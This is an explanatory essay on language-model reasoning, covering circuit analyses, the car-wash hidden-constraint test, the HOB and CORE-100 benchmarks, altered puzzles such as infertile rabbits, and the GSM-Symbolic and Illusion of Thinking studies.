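The researchers then searched for attention heads that one of the circuits left out. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the full model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of these errors and the extended one 75.1 percent, while agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of random heads helped less. So the original circuit excluded parts of the network that caused many of the errors.

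The gap varied between tasks. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 1 percent of the connections in Google's Gemma 2 reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's right choices and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Part of such a gap can arise because wrong choices tend to have narrow margins, so any small change to the network can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong choices with equal margins, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, and in one Llama 3.1 circuit the gap disappeared, but the gap on the GPT-2 sentences remained. A circuit that explains how a model solves a problem may therefore be little help in explaining why the model makes an attractive mistake.

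### Where facts and methods come from

Circuits show what a network does after training, but not which texts it learned this from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for those texts. Retraining a model without each document in turn would have taken far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate from the trained network how much each document raised or lowered the probability of an answer.

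They ranked 5 million documents in this way for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is tallest, and solved 40 mathematical ones step by step. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations.

For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer to 55 percent in the 500 most influential documents with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which faced more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. They did find documents containing answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these ranked lower, so the result wasn't simply due to a lack of such documents.

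The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method. The slope of a line through the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this formula or implemented it in code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly shared few influential documents.

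The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training text and could have missed the most influential ones, especially if the models had copied their solutions from a few rare pages. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because questions that looked similar but needed no calculation mostly didn't show the same overlap. I find this argument fairly convincing for simple mathematics, but the models could already solve at least 80 percent of these kinds of problem, so the study provides little evidence about problems they find hard.

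The importance of methods is compatible with the finding that models add with a bag of heuristics, because the two studies looked at different parts of the work. Asked to calculate (7 − 4) × 7, Cohere's smaller model first wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and then that 3 × 7 = 21. It could have learned this order of steps from worked examples and still used rough rules to produce each number.

Researchers can test the role of methods more directly by choosing the training text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks trained first on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Different kinds of sequence improved different algorithmic skills.

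### Putting the steps together

A model may be able to do each step of a problem but still fail to solve the whole problem. Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. They also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

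Dziri and colleagues broke calculations into steps to study how language models solved them. Multiplying 7 by 49, for example, involves 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28 and a carry. The models' correct answers tended to use combinations of steps that appeared more often in training. The researchers took this as a sign that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen rather than applying a general method. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't been trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. This suggests that the written steps often didn't produce the answer.

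Some digits of a product are also much easier to guess than others. If we number the digits of two numbers *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0, then digit *k* of their product is

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10, where s_k = Σ a_i b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

Here r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous digit, and "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. Take 47 × 86. The last digit needs only 7 × 6 = 42, which gives 2 and a carry of 4. The tens digit depends on all four digits, since 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, which gives 4 and a carry of 8. Then 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so the answer is 4042. A model can learn a simple rule for the last digit and can estimate the first from the sizes of the numbers, but for the middle digits it has to combine information from many positions. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a network trained only on questions and answers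 did not learn to do this. A network first trained with written steps, which were then gradually removed, did learn it.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that small errors would add up. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004 percent. This calculation assumes that nothing catches an error along the way. If the model instead makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises to about 74 percent.

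*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea by splitting multiplications into small tasks and voting on each one. The system solved every five-digit multiplication in its test and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. Models have also become much better at multiplying without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent of four-digit multiplications right when it was shown ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. But the same model got almost none right when a problem chained five to seven smaller operations.

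Written steps help with such chains because they break an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10, and addition. Its training did not include 7 × 49, but it did include every type of step in 7 × 4 × 10 + 7 × 9.

A model must also combine the steps, and current models sometimes fail at this. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could solve the separate steps of a mathematics problem but not the whole problem in 33 to 48 percent of problem families, depending on the model. Removing grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37 percent. For 18 families confirmed as real failures, the researchers then gave another small model the plan and the answer to every step. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. So combining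 the steps was usually possible for a model of that size, at least when it had the plan and correct results.

### Irrelevant details change people's answers too

Arithmetic has exact rules that people learn at school, but most everyday reasoning doesn't. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 language models 433 short questions about everyday situations, and tested 142 people on questions from the same set. Each question had two answer options. In one question, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Changing one word, so that the soup is on the table, makes "colder" the right answer.

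People got 71 percent of the answers right, where guessing would give 50 percent. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and often got it wrong when it was on the table. They also did worse when a question about north and south involved a painting than when it involved Chicago, although turning around doesn't change whether either one is north of you.

Some of the differences were very large. When Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said the same of stew. The mention of the stove can't explain this difference by itself, because both questions include it. It may still lead people to assume that somebody is heating the food, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same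 question again, so carelessness can't explain most of those errors.

Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people's answers best and was right only 61 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87 percent of the time, but they matched people less well because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

The researchers then looked for the source of the human-like pattern in the models' attention heads, which they also call neurons. To find heads that respond to content, they changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. To find heads that respond to the abstract relation, they changed something that should matter, such as replacing "north" with "south". They copied each head's activity from the changed question into the original one and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

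Both content-sensitive and abstract heads existed. Switching off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma quickly made its answers stop resembling people's, while switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The results were similar for 15 models combined.

This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help produce the human-like answers, but these heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt all later layers. Doing so also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off the other heads did. Random heads from the same layers would have made a better comparison.

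### The dispute over what counts as reasoning

Some researchers take this sensitivity to irrelevant details as evidence that language models don't reason. If a model understood that turning around doesn't move Chicago, they argue, it would also understand that turning around doesn't move a painting. They conclude that a model that solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure must be matching patterns in the text.

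Studdiford and Lupyan reply that this standard would rule out people too. People can state the rule for even numbers and still sometimes call 798 odd, and some who get it right insist that 798 is "less even" than 400. In their view, both people and language models do most of their everyday reasoning by pattern matching. They accept that people can also reason abstractly, since someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake.

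The human results undermine the assumption that people don't make these errors, but they don't show that people and models make them for the same reason. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce human mistakes without sharing the process behind them, and the human experiments had no equivalent of switching off parts of a network. The high scores of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 show that a language model can avoid many of these errors, but the researchers didn't examine how these two models do so.

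Findings about what the models do bear more directly on the dispute. The one-word changes show that many models don't apply the same rule regardless of content. But Claude uses the same parts of its network for sums, star tables and journal references, which is hard to explain if models only match surface wording.

No experiment can settle whether a bag of heuristics counts as reasoning, even one that shows what every neuron in Llama 3 does, because the answer depends on the definition of reasoning. Suppose someone works out that 226 − 68 is about 160 and must end in 8, and so answers 158. They were reasoning if reasoning only requires combining relevant information to reach a conclusion, but not if it requires a method that works for any two numbers.

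## When a noticeable cue outweighs an unstated condition

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI chat assistants whether it was better to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, so the right answer is to drive.

The short distance is a cue, a noticeable feature of a question that makes a familiar response more likely. Walking 50 metres is good advice for most errands. The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that the right answer depends on. As with the soup on the table, one detail changes the answer to a familiar kind of question.

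### How models and people answered

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) tested 53 models on the question for Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose driving. Over ten more tries, 5 chose it every time, 15 chose it some of the time, and 33 never did.

Ten tries give only a rough estimate. A model that chooses driving 20 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of never choosing it in ten tries, so a few of the 33 models may occasionally get the question right.

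The data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 percent of them chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. But more than a quarter of the people chose walking, so the mistake tempts people as well as models. Some of them may have been careless, since they only had to press one of two buttons. Opper had an interest in the result, because it sells tools for adding context to prompts and Wunderlich recommends added context as a remedy. But Opper published the data from every run.

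A right answer can be misleading because a model may reach it through irrelevant reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of its ten runs, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in one run that the car might have to go through the wash, but still chose walking.

### Whether the question is ambiguous

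Some social media users thought the question gave the models too little information, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, and the question does omit the car's location. Tabla's opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence vs Natural Vagueness* criticizes people for asking such questions without stating a goal. But the version it quotes leaves out the wish to wash the car, and without that goal, walking is reasonable advice.

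*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, replies that listeners normally fill such gaps with ordinary assumptions, for example that the person is with the car and the car works. The question's wording supports this, because people don't usually ask whether to drive if their car is somewhere else.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether telling the model where the car is prevents the error. With a car wash 100 metres away and only an instruction to act as an expert adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 runs. After Jo added that the user was at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20. So uncertainty about the car's location can explain some of the errors but not most of them.

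Chris Hay, a scientist IBM interviewed, thinks that most of the models that failed were small or had their extended reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. xAI's Grok 4.1 chose driving in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it, but Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro never chose driving.

Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky believes the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned the answer, but not all of them have. In a later poll on the same company's platform, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose walking and 12 driving. Some models may now know the answer from online discussions, though, so researchers need new questions.

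### How the distance and the constraint add up

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to find out how models combine the cue with the constraint. They used seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

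s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

This score is the log-odds of walking versus driving. It is positive when the model gives walking the higher probability, negative when it gives driving the higher probability, and zero when the two are equal. A score of 2.2, for example, means walking is about nine times as probable as driving.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, with an average score of −2.4.

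The researchers then repeated the question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and asked about going out for coffee at the same distances for comparison. Driving is the sensible answer for the car wash at every distance, whereas for coffee the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows.

If the constraint settled the decision, a model would prefer driving to the car wash however near it was, and the distance would hardly affect the score. Instead, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but from a lower starting point:

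s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number that stays roughly the same at every distance. The model therefore treats the need for the car as one more reason to drive and weighs it against the short distance.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
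| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking over driving by about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and about 134 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but the preference for walking such a short distance was stronger. At 2 kilometres, that preference was weak enough for the constraint to outweigh it.

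GPT-OSS-120B got the car-wash question right because it only slightly preferred walking even when the trip was for coffee, so a shift of about the same size was enough to reverse its answer. It did worse when the user had a flat tyre and needed a new one from a nearby tyre shop. In that case, the constraint lowered the score by only 0.5 on average, and the model preferred walking at the shortest distances.

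Some details of this account are less certain. The shift varies in some models, such as Qwen3-4B, where it was 13.9 points at 10 metres compared with an average of 10.1. A long distance is also another good reason to drive, so a score that falls with distance isn't in itself an error. The better evidence is that six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, even though the car had to be there in every case.

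The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning, which can produce strange results. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even when the shop was 100 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash in this experiment but chose driving only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test. So the scores describe a model's immediate preference and may not predict what it recommends in a full reply.

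A constraint can also outweigh a noticeable cue every time. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues gave models a choice between a shop that could provide the service the user needed and a cheaper one that couldn't, and varied the cheaper shop's price. Five of six models chose the shop that could provide the service, whatever the cheaper shop charged.

### Which constraints models miss

To test more kinds of constraint, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). On the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, 14 models answered 84 percent correctly on average. They did worst when an object had to be present, as at the car wash, answering 62 percent of those questions correctly. On other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that is closed or doesn't offer the service, they averaged between 82 and 93 percent.

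Nineteen of the scenarios had three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 percent as the cue became weaker, which fits the idea that models weigh the cue against the constraint. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest overall accuracy of the 14 models, despite its success with the car wash in the distance experiment.

### Asking again without the constraint

A model that always recommends driving would get every version of the car-wash question right. To catch it, we need a similar question with a different answer, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. HOB includes questions of this kind, but they usually differ from the originals in several ways, so a change in the model's answer may have another cause.

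Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions that differ only by a very small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. They included a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. They also finalized the questions before testing any model.

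Their measure of success is called selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always recommends driving has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it gets every question with the constraint right. A model that always recommends walking also scores 0. A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so it scores 1.

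Selectivity has a simple relation to ordinary accuracy. A model's average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + S)/2. Testing only the questions with the constraint overstates this by

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Testing a model only on questions with an unstated constraint overstates its overall accuracy when the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. GPT-5.4, for example, answered 92 percent of the questions with a constraint correctly, but only about 80 percent when the versions without one were included.

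Ten models answered each question seven times. The last column of this table gives p_A for the 16 pairs in which an object had to be present.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 96% |
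| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – |

Every model applied a constraint that was absent more often than it missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy when the constraint applied but ranked fourth in selectivity, because it often chose the same action after the constraint was removed. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same people's answers to select the questions.

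Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, though one is often more serious than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash to wash the car makes the trip pointless. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards recommending driving.

Several models still missed constraints about an object's presence. The ten models chose the right action in 73 percent of these cases on average, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the other kinds of constraint. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but results on HOB showed the same weakness.

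A model that grades answers can also apply a constraint that the question doesn't contain. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers to the edited questions and gave it a description of the original constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it graded all of them correctly.

These models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes on written questions. Kelly and colleagues found in November that 73 percent of the wrong answers to their elementary questions involved visual perception. The five best models got all four variants of a question right 86 percent of the time on average. A model that answers each variant correctly 97 percent of the time would get all four right about 89 percent of the time if its errors were independent, so many of the remaining errors may be occasional slips rather than mistakes that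 affect every variant.

### Impossible errands with plenty of numbers

The car-wash question contains only one number. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues used language models to generate 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, with an average of six numbers each. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per load, and the user asks how many trips this will take. Dividing 300 by 8 suggests 38 trips, but the sand would run straight out of the funnel.

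The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the request in 55 percent of cases. Eight models did so in fewer than 30 percent. These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that had already fooled strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself. The strict scoring also counted an answer as a failure if the model recognized the problem early but still did the calculation or made the plan. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 percent of its answers, although a user who read them would have seen the warning.

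Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers. Each number may have strengthened the cue, but these requests may also have been harder for other reasons.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took answers in which four models had recognized the problem but gone along with the request, and asked the models about the impossible premise by itself. The models explained the premise correctly more than 90 percent of the time. But the models' original answers had already shown that they knew about the problem, so the experiment provides no evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned it.

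### Prompts that make the model state the goal

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might help. In another part of the first study, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer under four headings: the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result. Job applicants use this method, called STAR, in interviews. With this prompt, the share of runs in which the model recommended driving rose from 0 to 85 percent (17 of 20). Adding the description of the user and her car raised it to 95 percent (19 of 20).

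Jo attributes the improvement to the second heading. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. This fits how written steps affect what follows, since driving is the natural continuation of a text about taking a car somewhere. But the model may already have been more likely to give one answer and worded the task to match.

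The improvement largely disappeared in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. Jo then used the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, which contained the same four headings among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

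Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four headings, and ended by recommending that the user drive. This illustrates the problem, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers under 60 words, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four headings, so we can't tell how many of its 100 correct answers depended on them.

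Both studies used only the version of the question in which driving is right, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have looked just as successful.

Li and colleagues had a related problem with their own results. On the project page for an earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* (2026), they advertised a prompt that told models to list a goal's preconditions before answering, calling it a "zero-cost fix" that raised HOB scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. The current version of the paper separates the scores for questions with and without a hidden constraint. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51 to 58 percent, but its score on questions with a hidden constraint fell from 67 to 57 percent. GPT-5.4 improved on both types of question.

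They then tested three prompts on the pairs in CORE-100, asking the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal down into steps or resources. They tried each prompt on four models and registered the 12 comparisons in advance so that they couldn't pick out the favourable ones afterwards. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, so they also applied a stricter threshold.

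Only one of the 12 comparisons showed an improvement that met this threshold. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a constraint applied, but made the model apply absent constraints 5 percentage points more often. In a further test, outside the 12 comparisons, models had to imagine that the most noticeable resource or place was unavailable. This reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, almost entirely because the model applied absent constraints more often.

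These results don't contradict Jo's first study. The four models already correctly answered 87 to 100 percent of the questions with a constraint, so they had little room to improve, while Sonnet 4.5 started from zero on the car wash question. Li and colleagues also didn't test the four STAR headings. Their results show that a prompt can make a model more cautious without making it better at recognizing when caution is necessary.

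Stating the constraint helped weaker models more than stronger ones. When the question included the missing fact, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80 to 97 percent. An irrelevant clause, such as one about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference. But a user who already knows which fact matters needs the model's advice less.

Wu and colleagues report larger gains from prompts. When they told GLM-5.1 to check first whether a task was physically possible, its success rate rose from 26 to 57 percent. But every request in their test was impossible, so they couldn't tell whether the model had also begun to reject reasonable requests.

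## Familiar problems with changed details

The car-wash question resembles thousands of other questions about short trips. Some researchers instead start from one famous problem and change a condition so that the usual answer becomes wrong. One such problem is a puzzle that the Italian mathematician Fibonacci posed in 1202. A newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then has another pair every month. Each new pair does the same, and no rabbit dies. How many pairs are there in the twelfth month?

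The pairs from the month before are still there, and every pair that was alive two months ago has now produced a new one. The number of pairs in month n is therefore

F_n = F_{n−1} + F_{n−2}

This gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 144 in the twelfth month. If the rabbits are permanently infertile, there are no births, so there is still one pair after a year.

A model that answers 144 to the original puzzle may have worked it out or seen the answer many times. On the altered puzzle, a model that follows the conditions will answer 1, while one that relies on recall will still answer 144. An answer of 89 would suggest a different problem, perhaps a miscounted month. So a low score on altered puzzles shows that a model relies on recall only if its wrong answers would have been right for the originals.

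People also overlook changed details. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know Noah built it.

In their 2026 survey, Song, Han and Goodman define robustness issues as inconsistent performance across minor variations of a question. They distinguish these from weaknesses in particular fields and from failures caused by a model's architecture, but one error could belong to several groups.

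### Infertile rabbits

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave models a version of the rabbit puzzle with a permanently infertile pair. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial and decided the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile. That assumption restores the original puzzle, in which every young pair is temporarily infertile, and the model returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

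The researchers wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten ideas. They also used language models to alter 84 mathematics problems, including 34 from the AIME, an American school competition, and a person checked the results. The table compares models with and without extended reasoning. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, while the other four can each run in both modes.

| Model | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with | AIME, without | AIME, with |
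|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54% | 51% | 46% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |

Extended reasoning lowered most of these scores, though some of the differences are small for tests of this size. In an older pair of Qwen models, however, the reasoning model scored higher on the puzzles than the ordinary model, 38 percent to 30 percent.

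On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B seems to have often started on the right solution and then abandoned it, so most of the failures didn't come from overlooking the new condition. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, found steps resembling the correct solution in the first 15 paragraphs of the chain of thought in 96 percent of the model's attempts with reasoning, but only 37 percent of the attempts ended in the right answer.

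Jang and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning followed the familiar solution by comparing each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs more similar to the original solution. Accuracy changed little up to a ratio of about 40 percent, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models got a problem wrong, the later parts of their reasoning tended to resemble the original solution more than the earlier parts did.

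Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30 to 51 percent but lowered its score on the originals from 73 to 29 percent. Longer reasoning doesn't always hurt performance on altered problems, since OpenAI's o4-mini did better on those from another mathematics test when it reasoned more.

Some of the mathematics problems are faulty. One asks for all real numbers x other than 1 that satisfy

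(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

Two of the six mathematics samples in the paper are faulty. In one, the answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 gets no credit. The other asks for the smallest value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1, but there is no smallest value because b can always be closer to 1. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to notice such faults, which would lower its score even though it reasoned correctly.

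A model may also reasonably suspect a typo, since few people would ask how fast infertile rabbits multiply. When the researchers added hints telling Qwen3-32B to take the problem as written, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent, depending on the hint. Wrongly suspecting a typo may therefore explain some of the errors, but even with the hints, the model did far better on the original problems.

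### New numbers and irrelevant facts

A milder test keeps a problem's solution method and changes only the names and numbers. In October 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. They reported in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) that changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. They also argued that if the models were really reasoning, their scores would vary less from one set of 100 problems to the next.

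Some variation is unavoidable, though. If a model has a probability p of solving each problem and its errors are independent, its score on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

The last column of the table gives this value for each model's average score.

| Model | Original problems | Average on new versions | Standard deviation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
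| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 | 4.4 |

All six models varied less than the formula predicts, which can happen when some problems are easy for a model and others are hard. So the variation by itself is not evidence against reasoning.

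The lower averages are harder to dismiss. Four of the models lost 6 to 8 points, and Gemma's loss is about 2.6 times its standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original problems in training, but the new numbers may also be harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys and the answer is 14, while its template draws totals of 100 or more and answers of 85 or more. However, the researchers checked that models could do arithmetic reliably in the ranges used in the templates. GPT-4o, the strongest of the six, lost almost nothing.

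The largest drops came from adding a fact that doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent.

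Subtracting the five kiwis is a mistake, but other added facts are ambiguous. If a problem mentions last month's price as well as the current one, a reader may wonder which to use. Apple didn't release its altered problems, so other researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 had Claude Opus 4.6 write new added facts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 initially showed drops similar to those in the original study. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 to remove every problem in which the added fact could reasonably matter. Only 117 of 945 problems remained, and on these the models lost at most about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

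GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its recovery must come from the choice of problems, not from progress between models. But the filter may have removed too many problems. If one language model considers an added fact possibly relevant, other models are likely to use it, even if a careful person would ignore it. A second model, acting as judge, would have kept 36 percent of the problems instead of 12. The replication makes the original drops poor evidence that models can't reason, but it doesn't show how often models are misled by facts that people would find clearly irrelevant.

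### Familiar puzzles at larger sizes

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another Apple study, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, changed only the size of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but N disks require at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

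Reasoning models did well on small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the towers grew. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning. Giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to carry out a general procedure.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude Opus. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but readers can check its main points. One is that models had to write out every move within an output limit. Suppose a move takes 10 tokens and the limit is 64,000 tokens. A 12-disk solution, which has 4,095 moves, would fit, but a 13-disk solution, which has 8,191, would not. Failures on the largest towers therefore don't measure reasoning.

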